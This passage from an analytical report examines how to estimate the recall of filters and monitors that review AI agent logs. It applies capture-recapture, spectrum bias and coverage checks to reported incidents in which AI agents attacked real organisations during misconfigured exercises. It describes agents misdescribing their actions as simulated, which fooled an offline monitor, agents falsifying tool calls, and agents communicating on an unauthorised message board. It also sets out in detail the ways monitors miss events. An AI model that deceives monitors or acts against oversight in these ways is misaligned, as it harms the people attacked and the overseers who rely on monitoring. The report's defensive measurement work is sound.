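Chapman's correction hardly helps when some defects are harder to find than others. In the last row, all defects are equally hard to find and the assumptions hold, but the inspectors find too few for the overlap to be informative. Log reviewers could easily have the same problem, with few severe events and low-recall filters.

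### Do filters miss the same events?

Filters can also miss the same events because they work in similar ways. The next table shows the average result for 100 events and two filters, each with 80% recall.

| Correlation between misses | Events missed by both | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

As the correlation between the two filters rises, they miss more of the same events, but the estimate of missed events falls. The estimate is therefore lowest when the second filter catches the fewest events that the first missed.

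Two keyword lists written by one team usually have correlated misses, because both reflect that team's ideas of what an incident looks like. If nobody on the team has thought of a technique, its name will be on neither list. Two language models can also have correlated misses, because they often work from the same rubric and transcript. If an agent describes a harmful action as routine maintenance, both models may accept the description.

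There is also evidence that language models make similar mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no connection between them.

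These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but log reviewers need to know how often both are wrong about the same record. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a second test, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating by a person makes all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

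*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) offers more direct evidence of shared failures. All 15 models failed on the same 1.6% of questions. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, all 15 would have failed together on only about one question in 33,000 if their errors were independent. Some of the questions they all failed may have had wrong answer keys, but the gap is very large. A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

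None of these tests involved agent logs, so we can't use their results to estimate the correlation for the table above, but they make it unsafe to assume the correlation is zero.

### More than two searches

A third filter makes it possible to estimate some of the dependence. There are then seven known counts, such as the events only A found and those A and B found but C missed. A *log-linear model* describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. One term for each filter represents how much it finds, and further terms represent the tendency of each pair to find the same events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) considers models with and without the pair terms. With all the pair terms and three filters, the estimated number of events missed by all is

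n(ABC) × n(A) × n(B) × n(C) / (n(AB) × n(AC) × n(BC))

Here n(A) counts events only A found, and n(AB) counts those A and B found but C did not. The formula assumes that A and B depend on each other to the same degree among events C found as among events C missed. This assumption can't be tested from the data, because the model has seven parameters for seven counts and always fits perfectly.

With three filters in the log of 20 easy and 20 hard events, the formula gives 14.6 missed events, which is exactly right, but only because the numbers happen to be symmetrical. If each filter finds hard events 5% of the time instead of 10%, the formula gives 4 missed events when there are actually 17. If the filters find only a few events, several of the seven counts will be zero, so the formula may give zero or no answer.

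Chao's estimator, published in 1987, needs only the number of events found exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂:

missed events = f₁² / (2f₂)

If all events are equally likely to be found, and each search has only a small chance of finding any one of them, the number of times an event is found follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The ratio of missed events to events found once is then 1/λ, and the ratio of events found twice to events found once is λ/2. Eliminating λ gives the formula. If some events are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the number missed on average, so its result is a lower bound. With only a few searches, k, the result also has to be multiplied by (k − 1)/k. The next table applies this corrected formula to the average counts in the log of 20 easy and 20 hard events.

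| Filters | Events found | Chao's estimate of missed events | Events actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.6 | 0.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 1.8 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 29.4 | 10.5 | 10.6 |

Extra filters help because several filters will find nearly all the easy events, so the events found only once or twice are mostly hard ones. This works only if the filters are independent and each has some chance of finding a hard event. An event that no filter can detect never enters the counts. Because Chao's bound is a lower bound, it can show that a review missed many events but not that it missed few.

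Reviewers can make filters less alike by building them on different signals. One might read the transcripts while another looks for unusual connections in network records. This makes shared misses less likely, but it can make the estimate too high if each filter specialises. Suppose A finds 90% of one kind of event and 10% of another, and B does the reverse. With 20 events of each kind, their finds overlap on only 3.6 events on average, which gives an estimated total of 111 instead of 40. Together, the filters miss fewer than four events on average. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate for someone worried about missed harm, but it could make a good pair of filters look useless.

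### How accurate has the method been?

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), the method entered the field in 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial defects and counting how many a tester found. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. Basin's 1973 version used two testers and replaced the planted defects with the real ones the first tester found.

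*A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) used eight requirements documents, each with between 15 and 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals at NASA had inspected each document separately. The researchers formed every possible pair of inspectors for each document and compared each pair's Lincoln-Petersen estimate with the true number of defects. The median estimate was 45% too low, so a typical pair's estimate for a document with 29 defects would have been about 16. Of the 139 pairs, 27 gave no estimate.

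With three inspectors, the corresponding model's estimate was still 34% too low. Chao's estimators came closer on average but were sometimes far too high. The worst estimate by any method with three inspectors was 15 times the true number. The study concludes that the methods are unusable in practice with fewer than four inspectors.

With four or more inspectors, models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others did better. Briand and colleagues, who analysed the same inspections, report median errors between 5% and 16% for these models. They recommend a *jackknife* estimator. For four inspectors, its simplest version takes the number of different defects found and adds three-quarters of the number that only one inspector found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favoured this estimator but that there was little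 experience of using it in practice.

Correcting the estimates for their usual error requires earlier cases with a known total, which log reviewers rarely have. If the estimates are typically 45% too low, multiplying them by 1.8 would centre them on the true total, but in *A Comprehensive Evaluation* this roughly tripled their variance.

Capture-recapture is also common in medicine, where epidemiologists use it to estimate how complete disease registers are. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* applies it to searches for medical studies. These uses are weak evidence of its accuracy, because the true totals are usually unknown.

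No published review of AI agent logs appears to have used the method. A similar case comes from *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026), a study of betting contracts about Africa and Latin America. In one check, a keyword search and a classifier based on meaning had 30 contracts in common, while 19 turned up in only one search and 26 in only the other. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 91, with an interval from 78 to 104. The two searches found 75 between them, so they apparently missed 16. Adegbenro acknowledges that the searches were not independent. If both tended to find the same contracts, they missed more than 16.

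The method can still help reviewers decide whether to search again. El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an estimate can be far from the true total and still lead to the right decision. Suppose two filters each find 20 severe events and share only 5. The estimated total is 80, which puts each filter's recall at 25%. If the filters tend to find the same events, their true recall is lower. If they specialise in different events, it may be higher, but it can't exceed 57%, because each filter found only 20 of the 35 known events. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to reject a filter. Two filters that miss the same events can also have a large overlap, so a large overlap is a poor reason to approve one.

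## When is a recall estimate wrong about the events that matter?

Reviewers measure a filter's recall on a test set and apply the result to the events in the log. If the filter caught 95 of 100 test positives, the confidence interval around 95% accounts for random variation in which cases were included in the test. It doesn't account for systematic differences between the test positives and the events in the log, which several ordinary features of a log review can produce.

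### Easy test cases

Suppose a log contains 100 severe events. In 90 of them the agent names the attack it is carrying out, and the filter catches 95% of these easy events. In the other 10 the agent uses an unfamiliar technique and says little about it, and the filter catches only 10% of these hard events. On average the filter misses 4.5 easy events and 9 hard ones, or 13 to 14 in total. If reviewers test the filter only on easy events, they will measure a recall of 95% and expect about 5 misses.

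More test positives of the same kind would not correct the estimate. With 1,000 easy positives, the 95% interval for recall would run from roughly 94% to 96%, but the true recall in this log is 86.5%.

Medical researchers call this *spectrum bias*. The developers of a blood test for cancer might try it on patients with advanced tumours and on healthy volunteers. If the test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 40% of early ones, they will measure a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 95%. Sensitivity will be much lower in a screening programme, where many tumours are early. The developers will also underestimate the number of false alarms, because real patients, unlike the healthy volunteers, often have other illnesses that set off the test.

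Both errors can occur in log reviews. For example, METR warns that the prompted misbehaviour in its MALT collection is often obvious. Harmless test records can also be too easy to classify. A filter that raises few false alarms on ordinary programming tasks may raise many on authorised hacking exercises, which look much like real attacks.

Reviewers can reduce spectrum bias by measuring recall separately for each kind of event. They then need to know how common each kind is, which they can't reliably estimate from the events they found. The next table holds recall at 95% for one kind and 10% for the other, and varies how common each kind is.

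| Hard events per 100 | True recall | Events missed | Hard events as a share of finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5 | 0% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 13.5 | 1% |
| 30 | 69.5% | 30.5 | 4% |
| 50 | 52.5% | 47.5 | 10% |

Even when half of all events are hard, nine out of ten events the filter finds are easy. Reviewers who know that recall on hard events is 10% can correct for this by multiplying the number of hard events found by ten. In the log with 10 hard events, the filter finds one on average, which gives the right estimate. But finding one hard event at 10% recall is compatible with there being as many as 45. The filter also has a 35% chance of finding none of the ten, and reviewers may then never learn that this kind of event exists.

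Lawyers have the same problem when they search for documents. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that most of the responsive documents in a typical case, perhaps 70% or more, resemble one another and may matter little, while a minority can be quite different and very important. A search could find all of the similar documents and none of the others, and still have a recall of 70%. Grossman and Cormack consider such a search deficient whatever its recall.

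Their remedy is to run extra keyword searches on the discarded documents to find as many kinds of responsive document as possible. These searches aren't random, so they can't support an estimate of recall. Grossman and Cormack argue that they work well when responsive documents are rare and reviewers can anticipate what the difficult ones look like. Log reviewers can search the same way, but only for techniques they can imagine.

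### Cases that the filter itself found

*Verification bias* arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a quick test detects 60 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for every patient who tests positive, but for only one in ten of those who test negative. The biopsies confirm the disease in the 60 patients the test detected and in 4 of the 40 it missed. Counting only confirmed cases gives a sensitivity of 60/64, or 94%, when it is really 60%.

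If the doctors picked the negative patients at random, each of the 4 missed cases they found represents ten patients. The test therefore missed about 40, and its sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or about 60%. If no patient with a negative result has a biopsy, the apparent sensitivity is 100%, and there are no data to correct it.

Log reviewers make the extreme version of this mistake when they label only flagged records and then use those labels to measure recall. The filter has flagged every severe event in that set, so its measured recall is always 100%. A less obvious version occurs when they test a new filter only on events that the old one found. In the log with 10 hard events, only about 1% of the old filter's finds are hard. A new filter that catches 95% of easy events and 90% of hard ones would score 95% on this test, while an exact copy of the old filter would score 100%. Yet over the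 whole log, the new filter would miss 8 fewer events out of 100 than the old one.

Research on software flaws has a similar limitation. Yu, Theisen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning*, tested a tool that suggests which source files engineers should inspect for security vulnerabilities. In a simulation using the Firefox browser's code, engineers with the tool found 95% of the vulnerable files after inspecting 20% of all files. But the simulation counted a file as vulnerable only if somebody had already found a vulnerability in it by November 2017, which was true of 271 of the 28,750 files. The 95% therefore doesn't cover flaws that nobody had found by then.

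The labels used to measure recall must also come from someone independent of the review. In a deliberately absurd example, Grossman and Cormack take a set of correct labels and change 30% of the responsive documents to "not responsive". Measured against the original labels, the altered set has a recall of 70%, which many lawyers consider adequate. But two competent teams agree on only about 70% of responsive documents, so a separate team would put its recall at no more than 49%. The same problem arises in a log review when one language model both filters the records and labels the test cases, because any event it misses is left out of both the number of events found and the total used to calculate recall.

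Filters that developers build in response to an incident need similar caution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports tests of several monitors on the transcripts of the company's first three break-ins. New monitors built to detect agents leaving their test environment caught this behaviour reliably. Two monitors with other purposes would each have caught only two of the three incidents. The second result is probably a better guide to how a monitor will do on an unfamiliar incident, though it rests on only three cases.

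Verification bias is easier to avoid than spectrum bias. Reviewers can label a random sample of the discarded records, or take positive test cases from a source that doesn't depend on the filter, such as victims' reports or network records.

### Are severe events easier or harder to detect?

A filter with 95% recall on all harmful events may have very different recall on the worst of them. There are plausible arguments that it would be higher and that it would be lower.

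Severe events may be easier to detect because they usually involve more steps. An agent can wrongly submit a web form in a single action, while the runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins lasted for hours. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of recognising each harmful action, it would catch 5% of events with one such action. It would recognise at least one action in about 95% of events with 60.

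This advantage also makes false alarms more common in long runs. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, a harmless run of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one flag. If reviewers require several flags per run to compensate, they lose some of the extra recall. The calculation also assumes the filter's errors are independent, but actions in the same run share a context, and a context that causes the filter to misclassify one action may cause it to misclassify all of them.

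However, severe events may be harder to detect because they are more likely to be new. Reviewers have few examples of them, and their rubrics describe what they have already seen. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers had a language model scan all their transcripts for deception. Follow-up analysis found a kind of deceptive behaviour that the scan had missed, and they had to add a separate scan for it.

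A model that reads a long transcript in pieces may miss an event because each piece looks like routine work. The transcript may also leave out facts needed to recognize harm, such as whether the agent ran a command on a practice machine, where it is harmless, or on a company's server, where it is a crime.

Anthropic's tests on its own incidents provide some evidence for each side. The company ran the transcripts through classifiers that detect hacking, through the safety check in its coding product's automatic mode, and through an *offline monitor*, which reads transcripts afterward.

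| Model in the incident | Turns flagged by hacking classifiers | Actions blocked by automatic mode | Actions flagged by offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | over 40% | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | over 40% | 55% | about 50% |
| Internal research model | over 40% | 7% | incident flagged, share not given |

The classifiers were reacting to hacking in general, since they also flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet. The first column is therefore weak evidence that severe events leave plenty of traces. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag too much there. A filter that flags nearly every exercise has excellent recall but barely reduces how much people have to read.

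The best evidence for the opposite view comes from the internal research model. Automatic mode blocked few of its actions, possibly because the run looked like a normal exercise. The offline monitor would have flagged the incident, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and said so. The monitor flagged none of the instructions, commands or results, perhaps because the transcript alone contains little sign that the model harmed anyone.

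Some serious flaws leave no trace in the data a filter uses. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for vulnerabilities in Firefox files that had appeared in crash reports. Those files contained 74% of the known vulnerabilities, so a filter based on crash reports can't find the other 26%, however serious they are.

Three incidents are too few to show which effect is usually stronger. But the incident that concerned Anthropic most, the one with Mythos 5, is also the one its offline monitor would probably have missed. So reviewers can't assume a filter will work at least as well on severe events as on mild ones.

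Evaluators should calculate recall for severe events using only the severe events in the test set. Suppose a filter catches 480 of 500 mild cases and 3 of 4 severe ones. Its pooled recall is 96%, with a narrow confidence interval, because nearly all the test cases are mild. For severe events, the test shows only that recall is at least 25%, at 95% confidence.

### Records with misleading content

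An agent's own account of its actions can mislead a filter that reads it. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, but it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged around 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the stated reasoning and showed the monitor everything else, it flagged about 50%.

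Both percentages are shares of the actions in a single incident, so neither is the monitor's recall. But they show how much a result can depend on text that a test set may lack. If reviewers measure a monitor's recall on generated transcripts in which the agent plainly describes its harmful actions, the figure won't apply to runs in which the agent describes such actions as harmless, whether or not it believes they are.

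Reviewers can run the filter on each record both with and without the reasoning, and keep any record that it flags in either version. A monitor that never saw the reasoning would probably have caught the Mythos 5 incident but missed the one with the internal research model, where the reasoning was apparently the only thing that led the monitor to flag the run. Running the filter on both versions takes about twice as much computation and produces more false alarms. The recall of the combination also needs its own test, on positives that include misleading accounts.

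The problem can persist even when the filter correctly passes on a real event. Wijk and colleagues used language models to analyse transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. They found that the models often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, under an innocuous description. The analysing model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. People who judge cases from such summaries may reject real events. They can guard against this by reading the relevant parts of the original transcript before they reject a case.

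### Missing records and activity nobody searched

Records can be unreliable even when a filter reads them correctly. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls (the commands an agent issues) in over 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts and said their classifier had missed some.

Records can also be incomplete. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended early, and others lost work when the agent's computing environment was reset. The investigators estimated that resets alone erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they began using an unauthorised message board. If harmful actions fall in these gaps, no filter can find them in the transcripts, and recall measured on complete transcripts will be too high.

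Larger gaps occur when whole records are missing. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected this set contained only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

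Wijk and colleagues measured the coverage of the larger set against a second source, a separate copy of the message board. They drew 100 messages from it at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent or its script, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity, but only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. With 7 of 100 actions missing, the second figure could be as low as about 87% at 95% confidence. This check takes little work and can be used on any log that reviewers can compare with an independent record, such as network traffic or billing data, but it only measures coverage of what that record contains. The agents also communicated outside the message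 board, and the copy of the board could not show how much of that communication the transcripts covered.

If events are equally common in the searched and unsearched activity, the share of all events that a review finds is

coverage × recall

With a recall of 90%, a review of the first set of transcripts would have found about 27% of events, and a review of the larger set about 81%. The formula overestimates the share found if events are concentrated in the omitted transcripts, as when Anthropic's first scan left out the transcripts that contained its fourth incident. A search with 99% coverage and 100% recall would miss every event if all of them were in the remaining 1%.

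A classifier's recall also doesn't matter for chats it never ran on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers against help with biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had retained. People then audited 62 flagged conversations that were not deliberate safety tests, and found no misuse that had given attackers usable help. How much this shows about the remaining millions of chats depends on Sonnet 5's recall for this kind of misuse and on how many conversations the company had kept.

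The same source reports that Anthropic had left this contractor system out of its risk assessment in February 2026. Reviewers can't estimate such omissions from the assessment itself, so they need a list of all systems that produce agent activity, made by someone other than the team that selected the log. Legal practice treats completeness separately from recall. For example, Grossman and Cormack's procedure for estimating recall assumes that someone has already established that the document collection is complete. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to "most" other internal use of its frontier agents, but readers can't convert "most" into a bound without a figure for the rest.

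### Errors by human readers

People who read the flagged records miss some of the events in them. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies of legal reviewers in which average recall was 59%, 50% and 52%. In the first study, individual results ranged from 25% to 80%. Yu and colleagues cite research on code inspection in which people overlooked 47% of defects on average.

Log reviewers may well do better with severe events, because part of the shortfall in legal review comes from disagreement about what counts as relevant, and a break-in is easier to define than relevance to a lawsuit. But even moderately good reviewers considerably reduce the recall of the whole process. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a keyword search, a classifier and human reviewers each have 70% recall, together they find only 34% of the responsive documents. At 85% each, they find 61%. Leaving out the keyword search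 would raise that to 72%, so Grossman and Cormack advise against using one before a classifier unless the cost requires it.

To measure the whole chain, they recommend a blind test by an expert who has the final say on each document. Reviewers draw four random samples:

| Source of the sample | Documents |
|---|---|
| Marked responsive by the human reviewers | 400 |
| Rejected by the human reviewers | 400 |
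| Dropped by the classifier | 1,600 |
| Dropped by the keyword search | 1,600 |

The reviewers mix the 4,000 documents in random order, and the expert judges them without knowing where any came from, because people's judgements change when they know a document has already been accepted or rejected. The reviewers then scale up each result to the size of its source and calculate end-to-end recall from the totals. Grossman and Cormack also suggest giving the sample to a second, equally qualified team. If that team agrees with the expert no more often than the original review did, much of the apparent shortfall is probably ordinary disagreement.

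For severe events in a log, the blind mixing is more useful than the sample sizes. Even if the expert finds no events in a sample of 1,600, there could still be roughly 2,000 among a million discarded records. But reviewers can add known positives to the mixture and count how many the expert recognises. Without real or planted events in the queue, they cannot tell a careful expert from one who rejects everything.

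A second reader is a more common safeguard. If two readers each independently find half of the vulnerabilities in a program, together they find 75%. For Firefox, reading every file twice would take 57,500 inspections instead of 28,750. Yu and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer inspections because the second reader checks only the files that the first reader cleared but the software still rates as suspicious. In a simulation where each reader missed half of the vulnerabilities, this method reached a recall of 81% with about 11,230 inspections, including the second readings.

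In the simulation, every vulnerability was equally easy to overlook. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so a second reader will usually add less than the calculation implies. A reader with different expertise may add more. For example, a security engineer might recognise an attack that a model-behaviour researcher missed, and the researcher might catch an agent's misleading explanation that the engineer missed.

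Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and mark harmless records as severe. This has little effect among the flagged records, where people can check each find again, but in a sample of discarded records it can make the recall estimate far too low. Suppose a filter found 8 events and discarded a million records, one of which contains a ninth. Its true recall is 8/9, or 89%. Reviewers read 3,000 of the discarded records and wrongly mark one in every 1,000 as severe. From these 3 false finds, they estimate that the filter missed 1,000 events and that its recall is below 1%.

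In general, if readers recognise a share *h* of real events and wrongly mark a share *f* of harmless records, the rate they observe is

observed rate = *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true rate. When *p* is one in a million and *f* is one in a thousand, the second term is about a thousand times larger than the first. The observed rate is then essentially a measurement of the readers' false alarms.

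False alarms take much less work to correct than misses. In the example, a second person has to check only 3 records to identify the false alarms. If a transcript is ambiguous, reviewers can look for outside evidence, such as the affected company's logs. To find events that the first reader missed, someone would have to reread the other 2,997 records. If nobody does this, reviewers should include the reader's recall in the bound, just as they would a filter's.

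People are also bad at judging their own recall. In a 1985 study that Grossman and Cormack describe, lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have made the search seem more complete than it was.

### Change over time

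A recall figure can become outdated even if the filter doesn't change. A new model's output may use different words for the same work, a new task may involve unfamiliar tools, and a new log format may put commands in a field that the text search doesn't read. In the last case, recall can suddenly fall to zero with no error message.

Anthropic's incidents show how much models from one developer can differ. Mythos 5 kept referring to its environment as a simulation. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. An early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, and in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. The offline monitor flagged about 50% of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack and about 1% of Mythos 5's, a difference that reviewers would have missed if they had tested the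 monitor only on Opus 4.7.

Filters for software flaws also work poorly on projects they weren't trained on. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on one project had to find vulnerabilities in another. With one method, engineers would have had to inspect 49% of the files to find 66% of the vulnerabilities. With another, they would have had to inspect 36% to find 70%. Yu and colleagues' own tool learns from the project it is searching, and finding 70% of the vulnerabilities in Firefox with it required inspecting about 8% of the files. The studies used different data, so these figures give only a rough idea of the gap.

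A log that spans several months may contain both old and new conditions. Suppose half of the events come from an old model, where recall is 90%, and half come from its successor, where recall is 30%. Overall recall is then 60%, but a test on only the old model's records would still give 90%.

Reviewers can't detect a change in recall from the number of events found alone. Suppose a filter finds 20 severe events in one quarter and 5 in the next. The number of severe events in the log may have fallen from 25 to about 6 while recall stayed at 80%, or it may have stayed at 25 while recall fell from 80% to 20%. A real fall in events is quite possible. In a simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. Reviewers need new test positives from the new model to tell the two explanations apart.

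Reviewers should repeat the recall test whenever a model, a type of task or the log format changes, and keep the results for each period separate. A fixed set of old test positives, converted to the new format, can reveal technical failures. Reviewers also need fresh cases to test whether the filter recognises new behaviour. Between tests, they can track the share of records that the filter flags. A sudden drop from 2% to 1% is easy to see in a large log and may mean that a search term no longer matches. A steady share is weaker evidence that the filter still works, because nearly all flagged records are harmless. Sometimes it may be better to wait for a new filter. After its incidents, Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk training environments paused, some of them until it could deploy an updated classifier.

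### Which checks expose these errors?

| Condition | Effect on the estimate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test positives are easier than the events in the log | Recall too high | Measure recall for each kind of event and vary the assumed mix |
| Test positives come from the filter's own finds | Recall too high, up to 100% | Label a random sample of discarded records, or use events from an independent source |
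| Mild and severe events are pooled | Recall for severe events too high or too low | Calculate recall from severe test positives alone |
| Agents' accounts of their actions are misleading | Recall usually too high | Run the filter with and without the stated reasoning, and test it on misleading accounts |
| Records are falsified or incomplete | Recall too high | Compare transcripts with an independent record of the same activity |
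| Some activity was never logged or searched | Number of missed events too low, even if recall is correct | Trace a random sample from an independent record to the searched log |
| Readers overlook events in flagged records | End-to-end recall too high if the test covers only the filter | Put known events in the readers' queue without telling them |
| Readers overlook events in sampled discards | Recall too high | Plant known events in the sample and adjust the bound for the readers' recall |
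| Readers raise false alarms on sampled discards | Recall too low, often by a large factor | Have a second person check every find against outside evidence |
| Models, tasks or log formats have changed | Recall usually too high | Repeat the test with fresh positives for each period |

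## How tight a bound do the published reviews of AI agent logs support?

Anthropic described its search of 481 million transcripts without giving a recall figure or an upper bound on missed events. Outsiders can calculate a bound from the counts it published, but the result ranges from four missed events to no limit, depending on how much weight they give to the incidents that the search found again. Smaller reviews by other organisations leave out different parts of the calculation.

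### Anthropic's three scans

Anthropic began its first review on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day, it had found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. People working at the lawyers' pace would have needed about 7,000 hours to get through those runs, so software must have done nearly all of the reading.

Anthropic had already selected the 141,006 runs from a larger set. To find every cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude could have reached the internet, it used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. Anthropic says it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts of evaluations in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered them in August, while assembling material for METR, and found a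 fourth incident there. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* dates that incident to January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The other three happened in April or later.

Anthropic does not say how many transcripts the agent had to choose from or how large the missed set was, so nobody outside the company can calculate the July review's coverage. The selection included three of the four incidents now known. With only four known incidents, its recall could be as low as 25% at 95% confidence.

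The blogger thezvi objects more broadly, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic noticed these incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted a search, although it had argued that its automated monitoring would reveal a model that persistently misbehaved. Routine monitoring caught none of the four incidents, so if they count as independent cases, its end-to-end recall for such incidents was at most 53%, at 95% confidence. Much of that shortfall may be due to gaps in coverage, because Anthropic says that monitoring these evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

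After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts. These included training environments, the logs of subagents, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. The first stage, the text search for signs of internet access, passed 9.2 million of the transcripts to Claude. Anthropic announced in September that the scan had found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

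METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, and neither organisation appears to have published a recall figure for the September scan.

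### What four known incidents can support

The bounds in the next table come from applying the earlier method for an uncertain recall to Anthropic's published counts, with 97.5% confidence for each of the two limits. Anthropic did not calculate these bounds.

| What counts as one test positive | Number, all found | Recall at least | Most events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run | 7 | 59% | 4 |
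| Each incident | 4 | 40% | 7 |
| The shared misconfiguration | 1 | 2.5% | 145 |

The first row overstates the evidence because the four runs against the same company were not independent tests. Anthropic also reports only that the scan found every incident again, which it could have done by flagging just one run from each incident.

A reasonable case for counting incidents is that they involved four different models, which used different techniques and responded differently to signs that their targets were real. But all four came from the misconfigured exercises of one company, Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some of its environments unintentionally allowed internet access. The same kind of fault also affected another developer, OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol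 exploited a real website during an Irregular evaluation that was supposed to be offline.

A filter could therefore find all four incidents because it is good at recognising hacking exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet. It could be far worse at finding other severe events, such as a coding agent misusing a customer's password. The last row is safer for a statement about severe events in general.

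If reviewers treat four incidents with a common cause as one test positive, they have to count missed events the same way. The 145 in that row is then a bound on separate causes, each of which could have produced any number of incidents. Bounding the number of incidents would require a further assumption about how many one cause can produce.

All three rows also depend on the assumption that the filter could have failed the test. A filter with a recall of 2% would find a single test positive only 2% of the time, so finding it is evidence against a recall that low. But if Anthropic chose its search terms and instructions with the known incidents in mind, and checked that they found those incidents, the filter would pass the test even if its recall for all other events were close to zero. The test would then rule out no value of recall and give no upper bound on missed events.

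Anthropic does not say whether it did this, but it had studied three of the four incidents before it designed the wider scan. The scan's first stage looks for internet access, which all four incidents had in common. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident later, but it too came from one of the company's own scans, so it is not an independent check. Victims did not provide one either, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the attacks.

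A better argument for the first stage is that an agent can't break into an outside system without contacting it, and most ways of doing so leave an address in the transcript. A search for public addresses could therefore have very high recall for break-ins. It could still miss an agent that uploads a package with a standard tool, which may not display an address, or one that runs a script whose contents are not in the log. It could also miss serious harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as sabotage of the company's own code.

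No similar argument applies to the second stage, in which Claude judged 9.2 million transcripts. One of Anthropic's offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's account of events. The second stage caught that incident, so it did better than the monitor in at least this case. Test positives would be most useful in the second stage.

Finally, the bounds apply only to the 481 million transcripts. Anthropic included "many" of its non-cyber evaluations, which implies that it left some out. It also can't search activity recorded elsewhere. For example, its assessment does not cover a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test. The UK's AISI ran that test and, as Anthropic points out, had deliberately given the model internet access.

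### A review of 122 runs

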